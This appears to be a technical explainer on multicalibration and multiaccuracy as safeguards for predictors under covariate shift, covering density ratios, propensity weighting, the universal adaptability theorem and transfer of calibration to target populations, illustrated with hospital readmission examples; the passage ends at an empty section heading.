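# Multicalibration as protection against covariate shift: universal adaptability, coverage under reweighting, and their limits

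## Covariate shift, density ratios and multicalibration

Covariate shift occurs when two populations contain different mixes of people, but outcomes depend on a person's characteristics in the same way in both. It is a common reason why a predictor that does well on its training population gives wrong averages on another. The standard remedy is to reweight the training data for each new population. Multicalibration is a condition on a predictor's errors that an analyst can check on the training population alone. Computer scientists devised it as a fairness condition, and it later turned out to protect estimates against many covariate shifts at once, including shifts toward populations nobody considered during training.

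### One hospital's records and everyone else's patients

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, motivate the problem with a hospital example. Sampling patients at random from across the United States requires many institutions to coordinate, while collecting records at a single hospital is cheap and easy. But one hospital's patients may be very different from the country's, or from those of another hospital across town. Suppose the first hospital has records of its past patients' characteristics and whether each patient came back within 30 days. The other hospitals have their patients' characteristics but not yet the outcomes, and each wants to estimate its own readmission rate.

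Patient populations can differ greatly even within one organisation. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* (Ren, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) compared psychiatric inpatient stays at four Boston hospitals in the same health system. The mean age was 34.9 at McLean Hospital and 45.7 at Massachusetts General. Black patients accounted for 5.1% of stays at McLean and 22.8% at Brigham and Women's. The 30-day readmission rate ranged from 21.1% at Faulkner Hospital to 43.3% at Massachusetts General.

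The characteristics are the covariates, X, and the outcome is Y (here 1 for a readmission and 0 otherwise). The source is the population that supplies the labelled records, which contain both X and Y. The target is the population where someone wants to use the predictor. Under covariate shift, the distribution of X changes between source and target while the distribution of Y given X stays the same. If the distribution of Y given X changes too, the problem is called concept shift, which is different and harder.

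The density ratio w(x) describes a covariate shift completely. It is how many times more common the covariates x are in the target than in the source:

w(x) = (share of the target with covariates x) / (share of the source with covariates x)

Take a made-up population with only two kinds of patient.

| Patients | Share of source | Share of target | Density ratio w | Readmission rate (both populations) |
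|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 10% |
| 65 and over | 20% | 60% | 3 | 30% |

The source's overall readmission rate is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 14%, and the target's is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 22%. Using the source's rate as an estimate for the target gives a result 8 percentage points too low, even though each kind of patient has the same readmission rate in both populations.

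Now write E for an average over the source. The ratio always has source average 1 (here 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3), and multiplying by it turns source averages into target averages:

target average of Y = E[w(X) · Y]

In the example this is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.30 = 0.04 + 0.18 = 22%, as it should be, because source share times ratio equals target share. The same identity holds for anything computed from X and Y, including a predictor's errors, and nearly every proof in this subject uses it in that form.

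### Two routes to a target average

Using the identity, an analyst can estimate the target's average by weighting each labelled source outcome by the density ratio w and taking the mean. The 2026 paper *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* credits the general strategy, importance weighting, to Shimodaira in 2000. The analyst has to estimate w, usually by pooling source and target records and fitting a model of which population a record came from. This model estimates the propensity score, the probability that a record with covariates x comes from the source. If the pool holds 1,000 records from each hospital, it contains 200 older patients from the source and 600 from the target, so an older patient's propensity score is 0.25. The odds of target against source are then 0.75/0.25 = 3, which is the density ratio. If the sample sizes differ, the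 analyst must rescale the odds by their ratio. Estimating w this way and averaging the weighted source outcomes is called inverse propensity weighting.

The other way is imputation, which fits a predictor p(x) of the outcome on the source, applies it to the target's patients, and averages the predictions. It requires no density ratio. If p(x) equals the true conditional mean E[Y | X = x], the answer is right for every target. In the example, it is again 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 22%.

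When there are many targets, weighting needs a new propensity model for each one. Kern and Kreuter, in slides titled *Universal Adaptability*, object that this puts the burden on the target communities, which may lack the data or staff to fit one. With imputation, the source hospital fits and publishes one predictor, and each target only has to average the predictor's output over local patients.

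Both routes need two assumptions. One is that Y given X is stable, which looks doubtful in the Boston data. Longer stays were associated with less readmission at Massachusetts General but more at Brigham and Women's and at Faulkner. The change of sign is not conclusive on its own, because a straight line fitted to a curved relationship can change slope when the mix of patients changes. Ren and colleagues also trained models on records weighted to resemble another hospital's patients, but this did not improve performance at that hospital. They suspect that their eight predictors were too few. If X omits a covariate that matters, a difference between hospitals in that covariate's distribution looks like concept shift.

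The other assumption is that the source covers the target, meaning that any kind of patient who occurs in the target also occurs in the source. Otherwise w would have to be infinite. Patient types that occur only in the source are not a problem, because they get weight zero. Kim and Kern (2022) state in lecture slides, also titled *Universal Adaptability*, that multicalibration "cannot create information" about groups the source lacks, and that propensity scoring can't either. Even when the source covers the target, it may contain too few patients of some kind for reweighting to be reliable. If older patients made up 1% of the source and 60% of the target, their ratio would be 60, and in a sample of 1,000 source records about ten people would carry 60% of the total weight.

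### Why accuracy on the source is not enough

Imputation can be unsafe even with a good predictor, because "good" normally means a small average error over the source, and patients who are rare there barely affect that average.

Most learning methods use regularisation, a penalty on complexity that keeps a model from fitting noise. Suppose the source hospital fits a linear regression of readmission on an indicator for age 65 and over, adding a penalty of 0.16 times the squared slope to the mean squared error. The true gap between the two kinds of patient is 20 points. With this penalty the fitted gap is 10, and the predictions come out at 12% for younger patients and 22% for older ones. (The rarer the older patients, the worse this gets: at 5% of the source, the same penalty would leave a gap of under 5 points.)

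This predictor looks excellent on the source. Its average prediction is 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.22 = 14%, which equals the true average, and its mean squared error is 0.1156, about 1.4% above the best possible 0.1140. On the target, its average prediction is 0.4 × 0.12 + 0.6 × 0.22 = 18%, while the true average is 22%. This 4-point error is still half the 8-point error from ignoring the shift altogether.

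Economists know this bias well. Chernozhukov, Newey and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning for Covariate Shifts*, correct for it by adding a weighted average of the source residuals:

average prediction on the target + E[w(X) · (Y − p(X))]

The residuals average −2 points for younger patients and +8 for older ones, so the correction is 0.8 × 0.5 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 3 × 0.08 = 4 points, which closes the gap. The method also tolerates some error in the weights, because the remaining bias is the average product of the error in w and the error in p. If the analyst had estimated the ratios as 0.625 and 2.5, weighting alone would give 20%, and the corrected prediction would give 21%.

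This still requires a separate set of weights for each target. But if E[w(X) · (Y − p(X))] is already zero for a given w, there is nothing to correct, so a predictor for which it is zero for many w's needs no correction on any of the corresponding targets.

Lower overall error doesn't guarantee lower bias within groups. In *Multicalibration Boosting*, Ye and Li (2026) simulated a population with five continuous covariates and two binary ones for gender and ethnicity, and compared a random forest (an average of many decision trees) with a linear model. The forest often had lower squared error but could still have larger bias within the demographic groups. Least squares makes the average product of the residuals and each feature zero, so when the group indicators are among the features, the linear model's average prediction in each group matches the average outcome on the fitting data. When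 Ye and Li withheld the indicators, the linear model's group biases grew.

### Calibration, multiaccuracy, multicalibration

A predictor is calibrated if its predictions match observed frequencies: among the days with a 60% forecast of rain, it rains on 60%. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give the formal version, which is that for every value v the predictor outputs,

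E[Y | p(X) = v] = v

Calibration by itself is weak. Gopalan and Hu point out that predicting the overall average for everybody is perfectly calibrated. In the hospital example, this means predicting 14% for every patient, which is wrong on the target by the full 8 points.

The stronger condition comes from work on fairness. *Multicalibration* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, 2018) addresses harm that arises while an algorithm learns, even from accurate data. The longer 2017 version gives the example of a lender and a community whose members repay less often on average. An algorithm could give everyone in the community the same low score. If that score equals the community's average, it is calibrated there, but members who would certainly have repaid get no loan. Calibration for a few large groups, such as race or sex taken one at a time, doesn't prevent this. The paper therefore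 requires calibration on every group in a large collection, such as all groups defined by combinations of four attributes. The groups may overlap and need not correspond to legally protected categories.

They defined a weaker condition as well, which later authors call multiaccuracy. Let C, the audit class, be the collection of groups, and for each group G let c(x) equal 1 inside G and 0 outside. A predictor is multiaccurate with tolerance a if, for every c in C,

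|E[c(X) · (Y − p(X))]| ≤ a

So the errors within each group roughly cancel. The shrunken hospital predictor fails this for older patients unless a is at least 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.016. (That number is the penalty times the fitted slope, 0.16 × 0.10. Regularisation breaks the least-squares condition by exactly that much.)

Errors can cancel in ugly ways, though. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a group in which everyone has probability 1/2, and a predictor that gives half of them 1 and the other half 0. The group average is perfect and every single prediction is terrible. Multicalibration rules this out by imposing the condition separately at each predicted value v:

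|E[c(X) · 1{p(X) = v} · (Y − v)]| ≤ a, for every c in C and every v

where 1{p(X) = v} equals 1 for patients who receive the prediction v and 0 for the rest. For continuous predictions one uses narrow intervals in place of single values. Summing over the values gives back multiaccuracy, with the tolerance multiplied by the number of values. The converse fails: Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, note that a multiaccurate predictor can still be overconfident within the groups in C.

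In either formula, c can be any real-valued function of the covariates, not just one that takes the values 0 and 1. It could be age in decades, for example, or 0.5 for younger patients and 3 for older ones. The condition then applies to a weighted subpopulation in which some people count more than others. Kim and colleagues use this version. They also use "multicalibration" for what we called multiaccuracy above, as they acknowledge in a footnote, so the two terms are easy to confuse when reading the literature.

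### A group is a reweighting

Take the source and throw away everyone outside a group G. What remains is a population with its own covariate distribution, and its density ratio relative to the source is

w(x) = 1/P(G) inside G, and 0 outside

where P(G) is the group's share of the source. For the older patients that is 1/0.2 = 5, and 0 for everyone else. A geriatric hospital that admits only such patients is a target population with this ratio. The predictor's average error there is E[w(X) · (Y − p(X))] = 5 × 0.016 = 8 points, which is also its average error on older patients at the source (30% against 22%). Kim and colleagues accordingly describe a subgroup as "its own extreme shift". Being fair to a group on average and being right about the average of a target made up of that group are the same equation.

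Milder shifts fit the same pattern. The target with 60% older patients is a blend of the two extreme ones, so its error is 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 8 = 4 points. The argument also extends from groups to real-valued functions. As Ye and Li spell out, any non-negative c with a positive source average defines a target, obtained by multiplying the source distribution by c(x) and dividing by E[c(X)] so that the shares add up to one. This is called a reweighting, or tilt, of the source, and its density ratio is c(x)/E[c(X)]. A fairness audit over C is therefore also an audit over all the target populations that functions in C define this way, though it uses no data from them. Kim and colleagues' universal adaptability theorem, which compares a predictor that passes this audit with inverse propensity weighting, builds on this result, as do the corresponding results for prediction sets (sets of candidate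 outcomes built to contain the true one with a stated probability).

Dividing by E[c(X)] weakens the guarantee when E[c(X)] is small. If a predictor is multiaccurate with tolerance a, its average error on the tilted population can be as large as a/E[c(X)], or a/P(G) for a group. With a = 0.01, the error is at most 5 percentage points for the geriatric hospital, but it can reach 50 points for a hospital that treats only a group making up 2% of the source, so the bound is of little use there. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the tolerance within each group and requiring every group to exceed a minimum size.

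## One predictor for the averages of many target populations

A predictor that passes an audit over C gives nearly correct averages on every tilt of the source by a function in C. Real target populations rarely match one of these tilts exactly, so a useful theorem must also cover populations that are only close to one. Kim and Kern proved such a theorem in 2022 with Shafi Goldwasser, Frauke Kreuter and Omer Reingold. They stated it as a comparison with inverse propensity weighting, which an analyst would otherwise use.

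### The statement

An analyst who uses weighting first chooses a class Σ of candidate propensity scores, then picks the member that best fits the pooled source and target records. The usual choice is logistic regression, where Σ contains every function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−(b₀ + b·x))), and b·x is a weighted sum of the covariates. Each candidate implies a density ratio, namely its odds of target against source:

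c_σ(x) = (1 − σ(x)) / σ(x)

This assumes a pool with equal numbers from the two populations. For logistic regression, the odds are exp(−(b₀ + b·x)). The audit class in the theorem, C(Σ), is the set of these odds for all σ in Σ. In their slides, Kim and Kern explain the idea as imagining the source data under each shift that Σ can describe and making sure that the predictor is valid on all of them.

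Weighting with σ estimates the target average of Y by E[c_σ(X) · Y]. Call the distance between this estimate and the truth the weighting error of σ. The misspecification error is something else. It measures how far the weights themselves are from the true density ratio w:

Δ(σ) = E[ |c_σ(X) − w(X)| ]

In the hospital example, an analyst who estimated the ratios as 0.625 and 2.5 instead of 0.5 and 3 would have a misspecification error of 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2, and a weighting error of 2 points. (The published formula for Δ has the odds upside down, as σ/(1 − σ), but the weights and the proof require (1 − σ)/σ. It matters: scores of 0.1 and 0.2 are only 0.14 apart in the published form, yet they imply weights of 9 and 4.)

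Now let outcomes and predictions both lie between 0 and 1. A predictor p is (Σ, β)-universally adaptable if, for every target,

|target average of p − target average of Y| ≤ (weighting error of σ*) + β

where σ* is the member of Σ that best fits that target. The theorem is that if p is multiaccurate over C(Σ) with tolerance a, then for any target and any σ in Σ the inequality holds with β = a + Δ(σ).

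So β varies with the target. If Σ contains the true propensity score, Δ is zero and the predictor's average is off by at most a. If Σ describes the shift badly, β is large and the guarantee is weak.

As Kim and Kern point out, the true conditional mean E[Y | X = x] is universally adaptable with β = 0, whatever Σ is. But nobody can learn it exactly from realistic amounts of data. It is also more than the task requires, because it is valid under every possible shift, and the theorem requires validity only under the shifts in Σ.

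### The proof

The identity for density ratios turns the predictor's error on the target into a source average, E[w(X) · (p(X) − Y)]. Pick any σ in Σ and split w into c_σ plus a remainder, w − c_σ. Then split the remainder's contribution into a part with p and a part with Y:

E[w · (p − Y)] = E[c_σ · (p − Y)] + E[(w − c_σ) · p] + E[(c_σ − w) · Y]

The first term is at most a in size, because p is multiaccurate and c_σ belongs to the audit class. The second is at most Δ(σ), because p lies between 0 and 1. The third is the difference between the weighting estimate E[c_σ · Y] and the true target average E[w · Y], so its size is the weighting error of σ. Adding the three sizes and choosing σ = σ* gives the theorem for the best-fitting score. (The extension to every other σ in Σ takes one more step, which comes below.)

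None of these steps groups people by predicted value, so multiaccuracy is enough. Kim and Kern note this, and Deng, Dwork and Zhang (2023) repeat it in *HappyMap* when they restate the result. Multicalibration is worth the extra effort only for someone who also wants the predictions to stay calibrated after the shift.

Only the identity at the start relies on the assumption of covariate shift. If the distribution of Y given X differs in the target population, E[w(X) · Y] is no longer the target average, and neither a nor Δ accounts for the difference.

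Ye and Li prove a version for outcomes that don't lie between 0 and 1, such as costs. They use the same split, but multiply the root-mean-square difference between the weights by a bound on the root-mean-square size of the predictions and of the conditional mean of Y.

### A predictor that is wrong about everyone

Suppose a population has two binary attributes, A and B, with equal numbers of people in each of the four combinations. The true rate of the outcome is 0.7 when A = B and 0.3 otherwise. The predictor gives 0.5 to everybody.

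| A | B | Source share | True rate | Prediction | Ratio, target 1 | Ratio, target 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 25% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Let the audit class contain the indicators of the four single-attribute groups A = 1, A = 0, B = 1 and B = 0. Each group consists of two equally sized cells, one with rate 0.7 and one with rate 0.3, so its average outcome is 0.5. The predictor is therefore multiaccurate over this class with tolerance zero, even though it is off by 0.2 in every cell.

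In target 1, people with A = 1 are 1.6 times as common as in the source and people with A = 0 are 0.4 times as common. They make up 80% and 20% of the target. The true average there is

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.5

and the average prediction is also 0.5. No luck is involved. The density ratio is 1.6 times the indicator of A = 1 plus 0.4 times the indicator of A = 0, so the target error is 1.6 times the first group's error plus 0.4 times the second's, and both are zero. If each had been as large as 0.01, the target error could have reached 0.02.

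Both attributes can shift at once, as in target 2, where 75% of people have A = 1 and 65% have B = 1. Its ratio equals 0.2, plus 1.0 where A = 1, plus 0.6 where B = 1. This is again a weighted sum of the group indicators, because the constant 0.2 is 0.2 times the sum of the indicators of A = 1 and A = 0. The cell errors, weighted by 1.8, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.2, cancel again, and the true average is 0.5.

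The constant prediction fails on a target where A and B agree more often than in the source, because no sum of indicators for A and B can reproduce that target's ratio. Even an ordinary logistic model with separate terms for A and B can produce such a ratio, since its odds multiply across the two attributes instead of adding. Protecting against the shifts in a logistic Σ therefore requires auditing with the odds themselves, or with functions rich enough to approximate them, rather than with only the covariates that went into the model.

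### What "competes with propensity scoring" means

The phrase comes from the subtitle of the 2022 paper, and it is easy to read too much into it. In the proof, splitting the remainder into a part with p and a part with Y served only to make the weighting error appear. Leave the remainder whole, and the bound gets shorter:

|E[w · (p − Y)]| ≤ |E[c_σ · (p − Y)]| + E[ |w − c_σ| · |p − Y| ] ≤ a + Δ(σ)

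The last step works because p and Y both lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1. The bound holds for every σ in Σ. Adding the weighting error of σ* to the right-hand side, which can only make it larger, gives the full theorem.

So the theorem follows from a bound that doesn't involve propensity weighting. The inequality in the definition would still hold if any other non-negative number replaced the weighting error.

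The error of weighting is |E[(c_σ − w) · Y]|, which is at most Δ(σ), so the two methods share this guarantee up to the tolerance a. If the fitted weights average to 1, weighting has a better worst case of Δ(σ)/2, because subtracting 1/2 from every outcome leaves the error unchanged and Y − 1/2 is at most 1/2 in size. The actual errors of the two methods may still not be close, because errors in the weights can cancel and make the error of weighting much smaller than Δ(σ).

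For target 1, suppose Σ contains only the constant score 1/2. Then C(Σ) contains only the constant function 1, and "weighting" means taking the plain source average. The misspecification error is 0.6, since each true ratio, 1.6 or 0.4, is 0.6 away from 1. The source average is still exactly right for the target, at 0.5. A predictor that gives 1 to everyone with A = 1 and 0 to everyone else also has a source average of 0.5, so it passes the audit with tolerance zero. Its target average is 0.8, which is too high by 0.3, half the error of 0.6 that the theorem allows.

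A predictor can also do better than weighting. With the same Σ in the hospital example, weighting is wrong by the full 8 points, while a predictor equal to the true rates is exact. Which method does better on actual populations has to be tested, and Kim and Kern did so on US health surveys.

There is a closer competitor than plain weighting, namely the corrected estimate of Chernozhukov and colleagues, which adds a weighted average of the source residuals to the average prediction. If p is multiaccurate over C(Σ), that correction is at most a for every set of weights in the class, so the uncorrected average is already within a of the corrected one. Its remaining bias, apart from a, is the same average product of two errors:

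E[ (w(X) − c_σ(X)) · (p(X) − E[Y | X]) ]

This product is small if either factor is small. In the table above, the constant prediction is off by 0.2 in every cell, so its error on target 1 is at most 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, rather than 0.6, even with the one-function class of the last example.

*Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts* (Kern, Kim and Zhou, 2024) makes this connection for treatment effects. CATE is the conditional average treatment effect, the average effect among people with given covariates. The paper shows that averaging multiaccurate predictions approximates a doubly robust estimate, which is right if either the outcome model or the weights are right. In this version, it is enough that the original outcome models were consistent or that the audit class contains the inverse probabilities of treatment. The analyst never has to estimate those probabilities.

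### How the tolerance grows with the weights

So far a has been the tolerance for the density ratio. Audits rarely work on that scale, and with a logistic Σ they can't. If the intercept b₀ is unrestricted, C(Σ) contains every positive multiple of each of its members. Multiplying an audit function by 1,000 multiplies its violation by 1,000, so a fixed tolerance for all the multiples would force every violation to be zero. Ye and Li note that the requirement is ill-posed unless something limits the size of the audit functions. Deng and colleagues limit their size in one theorem by requiring the scores to stay above a fixed positive number. For instance, if no score is below 0.1, no weight exceeds 0.9/0.1 = 9.

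A common convention is to scale audit functions to lie between 0 and 1. The error on the target can then be as large as *a* divided by the source average of the audit function, as for any tilt. If the density ratio *w* has maximum *M*, the scaled function is *w*(*x*)/*M*. Its source average is 1/*M* because *w* averages 1 on the source, so the bound on the target is *M* · *a*.

For target 1, the scaled weight is 1 where A = 1 and 0.25 where A = 0, with an average of 0.625. Dividing an audit tolerance of 0.01 by this average gives an error bound of 0.016 on the target. An analyst who wants errors below 2 percentage points on every target with ratios up to 10 needs an audit tolerance of 0.002.

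The bound is sometimes smaller than one would expect from the largest ratio. In Ye and Li's version, for any function h in the audit class and any positive constant K, the error is at most a/K plus a term for the distance between w and h/K, so h/K does not have to match w exactly.

Suppose a group makes up 0.2% of the source and 10% of the target, so its ratio is 50 and everyone else's is 0.9/0.998, about 0.90. With a = 0.01, matching w exactly gives a bound of 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, or 50 percentage points. But if the audit class contains the constant function 1, we can use the ratio 0.90 for everyone, including the small group. The tolerance then contributes 0.9 points, and the misspecification error is 0.002 × (50 − 0.90), or 9.8 points. The total is about 11 points, which makes sense because being completely wrong about a tenth of the target can move its average by at most 10 points.

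### Which data each method needs

Kim and Kern compare the two methods by what an analyst must have at each stage.

| | Propensity weighting | One multiaccurate predictor |
|---|---|---|
| What the analyst fits | A propensity score, again for each target | A predictor, once |
| Data for fitting | Covariates from the source and from the target | Covariates and outcomes from the source |
| Data for the estimate | Covariates and outcomes from the source, weighted | Covariates from the target |

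Neither method uses outcomes from the target. Weighting requires either the target hospital to share its patients' characteristics or the source hospital to share its labelled records. Imputation requires the source hospital to share only the predictor. Bruns-Smith, Xie and Feller (2025), in *Ridge Boosting is Both Robust and Efficient*, mention privacy as a reason why estimating density ratios for each target hospital may be infeasible.

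The target hospital still has to record the same covariates in the same way, and it needs enough patients to keep sampling error small. An average of predictions over n randomly sampled patients has a standard error of at most 0.5/√n, or 2.5 percentage points for 400 patients, in addition to the errors in the theorem.

Weighting has an advantage not shown in the table, which is that an analyst who has seen the target can choose Σ to suit it, whereas the source hospital has to fix its audit class before it knows who will use the predictor. For example, the analyst can add an interaction between age and diagnosis if the two populations differ in that respect. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the source hospital's limitation, describing Σ as a family that "it is hoped" captures the propensity ratios of interest.

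### From target averages to other summaries

People also use predictors to compute things other than the average outcome in another population. An economist with a model of household spending may want the average slope in income, which is how much more households would spend per extra dollar. Bruns-Smith and colleagues show that the same argument covers this and many other summaries once something more general replaces the density ratio.

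Write γ(x) for the true conditional mean E[Y | X = x]. A summary θ takes a function f of the covariates and returns a number, θ(f) = E[m(f, X)], where m is some formula for what to compute at each X. The quantity the analyst wants is θ(γ). The argument requires two properties:

- θ is linear. The summary of a sum of two functions is the sum of their summaries, and doubling f doubles θ(f).
- θ is continuous. For some constant K, θ(f)² ≤ K · E[f(X)²] for every f with a finite mean square, so a function that is small on average has a small summary.

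A theorem named after the mathematician Frigyes Riesz then supplies a unique function r(x), the Riesz representer of θ, such that

θ(f) = E[r(X) · f(X)]

for every f with a finite mean square. In other words, every such summary is a weighted source average, and r is the weight.

| Summary | θ(f) | Riesz representer r |
|---|---|---|
| Average in a target population | Target average of f | The density ratio w(x) |
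| Average if everyone were 70 | E[f(70, other covariates)] | 1/P(age = 70 given the other covariates) for people aged 70, and 0 for the rest |
| Average slope in x₁, where x₁ is standard normal and independent of the other covariates | E[∂f/∂x₁] | x₁ |

For the target average, continuity means that w has a finite mean square, which is somewhat stronger than the earlier requirement that the source cover the target. The second row comes up in their study of income in retirement, which uses one predictor to estimate 25 such averages, one for each age from 65 to 89. The representer in the third row follows from integration by parts. It is negative for half the population, so it isn't the density ratio of any target.

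Their first proposition is the counterpart of universal adaptability. Take a set of summaries, and let the audit class consist of their Riesz representers. If p is multiaccurate over that class with tolerance a, then for every summary in the set,

|θ(p) − θ(γ)| ≤ a

The proof uses linearity to write the difference as θ(p − γ), which equals E[r(X) · (p(X) − γ(X))]. Since γ(X) is the average of Y given X, this is E[r(X) · (p(X) − Y)], and multiaccuracy bounds its absolute value by a. The bound has no misspecification term because the proposition assumes that the class contains r exactly. If the class contains only an approximation c, the earlier split adds E[ |r − c| · |p − γ| ] to the bound.

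A predictor can give the correct average slope even if most of its individual predictions are wrong. Let x be standard normal and let the true conditional mean be x³, whose average slope is E[3x²] = 3. The line p(x) = 3x approximates x³ poorly. At x = 3, for example, it gives 9 where the true value is 27. But E[x · (x³ − 3x)] = 3 − 3 = 0, so it passes the audit against the function x, and its slope is also 3.

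Treatment effects fit the same scheme, and there two reweightings combine into one. Kern and colleagues fit one outcome model to treated patients and one to untreated patients, and take the difference of their predictions as the estimated effect. To estimate the average effect in a new population, the model for the treated needs the density ratio between that population and the treated patients, which is

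w(x) · P(treated) / P(treated given x)

Suppose that half of all source patients received a drug but only 10% of those over 80 did, and that people over 80 are twice as common in the target as in the source. The ratio of their share of the target to their share of the treated source patients is then 2 × 0.5/0.1 = 10. If the audit class contains this ratio and the matching one for the untreated, each model's average on the target is off by at most *a*, and the estimated average effect is off by at most 2*a*.

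This relies on the covariates explaining, apart from chance, who received the drug. Kern and colleagues also consider the case where an unrecorded factor influenced both treatment and outcome. For that case, they assume that the audit class contains suitable weights and concede that nobody can verify this assumption from the observational data alone.

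## When calibration and prediction accuracy also carry over

The guarantees so far concern averages over a whole target population. That may be enough for a hospital that only wants to know how many beds to keep free. But if the hospital phones every patient with a predicted readmission risk of 40%, it needs that figure to be accurate for that group, which a correct overall average doesn't ensure.

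### A correct average with wrong risks

Suppose a source hospital has equal numbers of patients in the four rows below, and its predictor uses only whether a patient had an earlier admission.

| Age | Earlier admission | Source share | Target share | True rate | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | No | 25% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Under 65 | Yes | 25% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| 65 and over | No | 25% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
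| 65 and over | Yes | 25% | 40% | 30% | 40% |

This predictor is calibrated on the source. Patients with a prediction of 20% are split equally between true rates of 10% and 30%, and those with a prediction of 40% are split equally between true rates of 50% and 30%. The predictor is also multiaccurate over the two age groups with tolerance zero, because the average outcome and the average prediction are both 30% in each group.

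The target has more older patients. Its density ratio is 1.6 for them and 0.4 for the rest, which is a weighted sum of the two age indicators, so the average prediction stays exactly right at 30%. But the predictor is no longer calibrated. Among target patients with a prediction of 20%, the true rate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%. Among those with a prediction of 40%, it is 34%, so the true rates of the two groups differ by 8 percentage points while their predictions differ by 20.

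A multicalibration audit over the age groups would have detected this in the source data, where 30% of older patients with a prediction of 20% come back.

### Calibration on the target

If the audit class contains the density ratio w, and p is multicalibrated over it with tolerance a, then p is approximately calibrated on the target. The proof applies the density-ratio identity to the errors at one predicted value v:

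target average of 1{p(X) = v} · (Y − v) = E[w(X) · 1{p(X) = v} · (Y − v)]

Multicalibration bounds the right-hand side by a. Dividing by the share of target patients who receive the prediction v then bounds the gap between v and the true rate among them. As with small groups, the bound is of little use for a prediction that few patients receive. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) credits the result to Kim and colleagues.

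If the class contains only an approximation c to the ratio w, the gaps at the m predicted values, each weighted by its share of the target, sum to at most m · a + E[ |w(X) − c(X)| ]. The misspecification error is added only once, rather than m times, because each patient has only one predicted value.

Calibration on the target also limits what the target hospital could gain by relabelling the predictions. In the example, replacing 20% with 26% and 40% with 34% lowers the mean squared error by 0.06² = 0.0036. In general, the best relabelling lowers it by the average squared calibration gap. Wu and colleagues bound this gain by 2√e, where e is the average squared violation that the source audit allows for w. (They prove it for shifts that change Y given X as well, with audit functions that may depend on the outcome.)

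### Calibration within groups on the target

A predictor can be calibrated on the target as a whole and still be wrong for groups within it. The earlier population with attributes A and B is an example. The true rate there is 0.7 when A = B and 0.3 otherwise, and the predictor gives everybody 0.5. Because it has only one predicted value, it is multicalibrated over the four single-attribute groups with tolerance zero. In the target where 80% of people have A = 1, its average is still right. But the people there with B = 1 now mostly have A = 1 too, and their true rate is

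0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

so the prediction is 12 points too low for them, and 12 points too high for people with B = 0. The source audit covered the shift in A and the group B = 1 separately, but never together.

The remedy is to audit with products. Let C be the group functions that matter on the target and let W be a set of density ratios. Ye and Li prove that if p is multicalibrated on the source over all products of a ratio in W and a function in C, then it is multicalibrated over C on the target. For any c in C and any candidate ratio u in W,

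target average of c · (Y − p) = E[u · c · (Y − p)] + E[(w − u) · c · (Y − p)]

The first term is at most a, because u · c belongs to the audit class. If c and Y − p both lie between −1 and 1, the second is at most E[ |w − u| ], the misspecification error again. To get calibration at each predicted value, C must include the group indicators multiplied by 1{p(X) = v}. (Ye and Li assume only that the root-mean-square sizes of c and of the error terms are bounded. That isn't enough for this step, since a product of three such functions can have an infinite average.)

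Products make the audit much larger. With 50 groups, 200 ratios and 10 predicted values, there are 100,000 conditions to check.

### Near-optimal squared error

A predictor can easily be calibrated without being useful. In the hospital example, a predictor that gives every patient 30% is multicalibrated over the age groups and stays calibrated on the target, but it doesn't help the hospital decide whom to phone. Its mean squared error on the source is 0.02 above the best possible, twice the excess of the predictor that lost its calibration.

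Wu and colleagues give conditions under which multicalibration on the source implies accurate individual predictions on every covered target. The audit class must be closed under scaling and adding constants, and must satisfy two further conditions.

One condition is that the class is closed under multiplication by the density ratios. If h is in the class and w is the density ratio of a covered target, then w · h must be in the class too. Since the class contains the constant 1, it also contains w, then w², and so on. Limited-depth decision trees generally don't meet this condition. The set of all functions that are constant on each cell of a fixed partition does, if the ratios are also constant on each cell.

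The other condition is weak learning, which applies to any set G of people that makes up more than a share ρ of a covered target. The best constant prediction for G is its average outcome. If the true conditional mean E[Y | X] has a squared error on G that is lower than this constant's by more than γ, then some function in the audit class must also improve on the constant by more than γ, though that function may be far from E[Y | X].

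The population with attributes A and B shows how this can fail. The true rates have a squared error 0.2² = 0.04 lower than the constant 0.5, but no sum of a function of A and a function of B improves on the constant. A class made only of those sums therefore fails the condition for γ = 0.03, and the constant predictor passes every audit with that class while its error stays 0.04 above the best possible. Adding the indicator of A = B to the class would let an audit detect the problem.

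To see how weak learning produces accuracy, take the people with p(X) = v and suppose that v is their average outcome. If some h in the class beats v on this set by more than γ, then expanding the squares gives

E[2(h(X) − v)(Y − v) − (h(X) − v)² | p(X) = v] > γ

The squared term can only reduce the total, and Y − v averages zero on this set, so E[h(X) · (Y − v) | p(X) = v] must exceed γ/2. Multicalibration rules out a correlation that large, so no h improves on v by that much. By the weak learning assumption, the true conditional mean E[Y | X] doesn't either.

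The argument leaves out sets that are too small for the weak-learning condition. With m predicted values and ρ = γ/m, these sets together make up at most a share γ of the target. Wu and colleagues allow another γ because v only approximately equals the average outcome, and conclude that the mean squared error of p on every covered target is at most 3γ above the best possible. The accuracy argument comes from Globus-Harris and colleagues, who proved it for a single population.

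### How small the tolerance has to be

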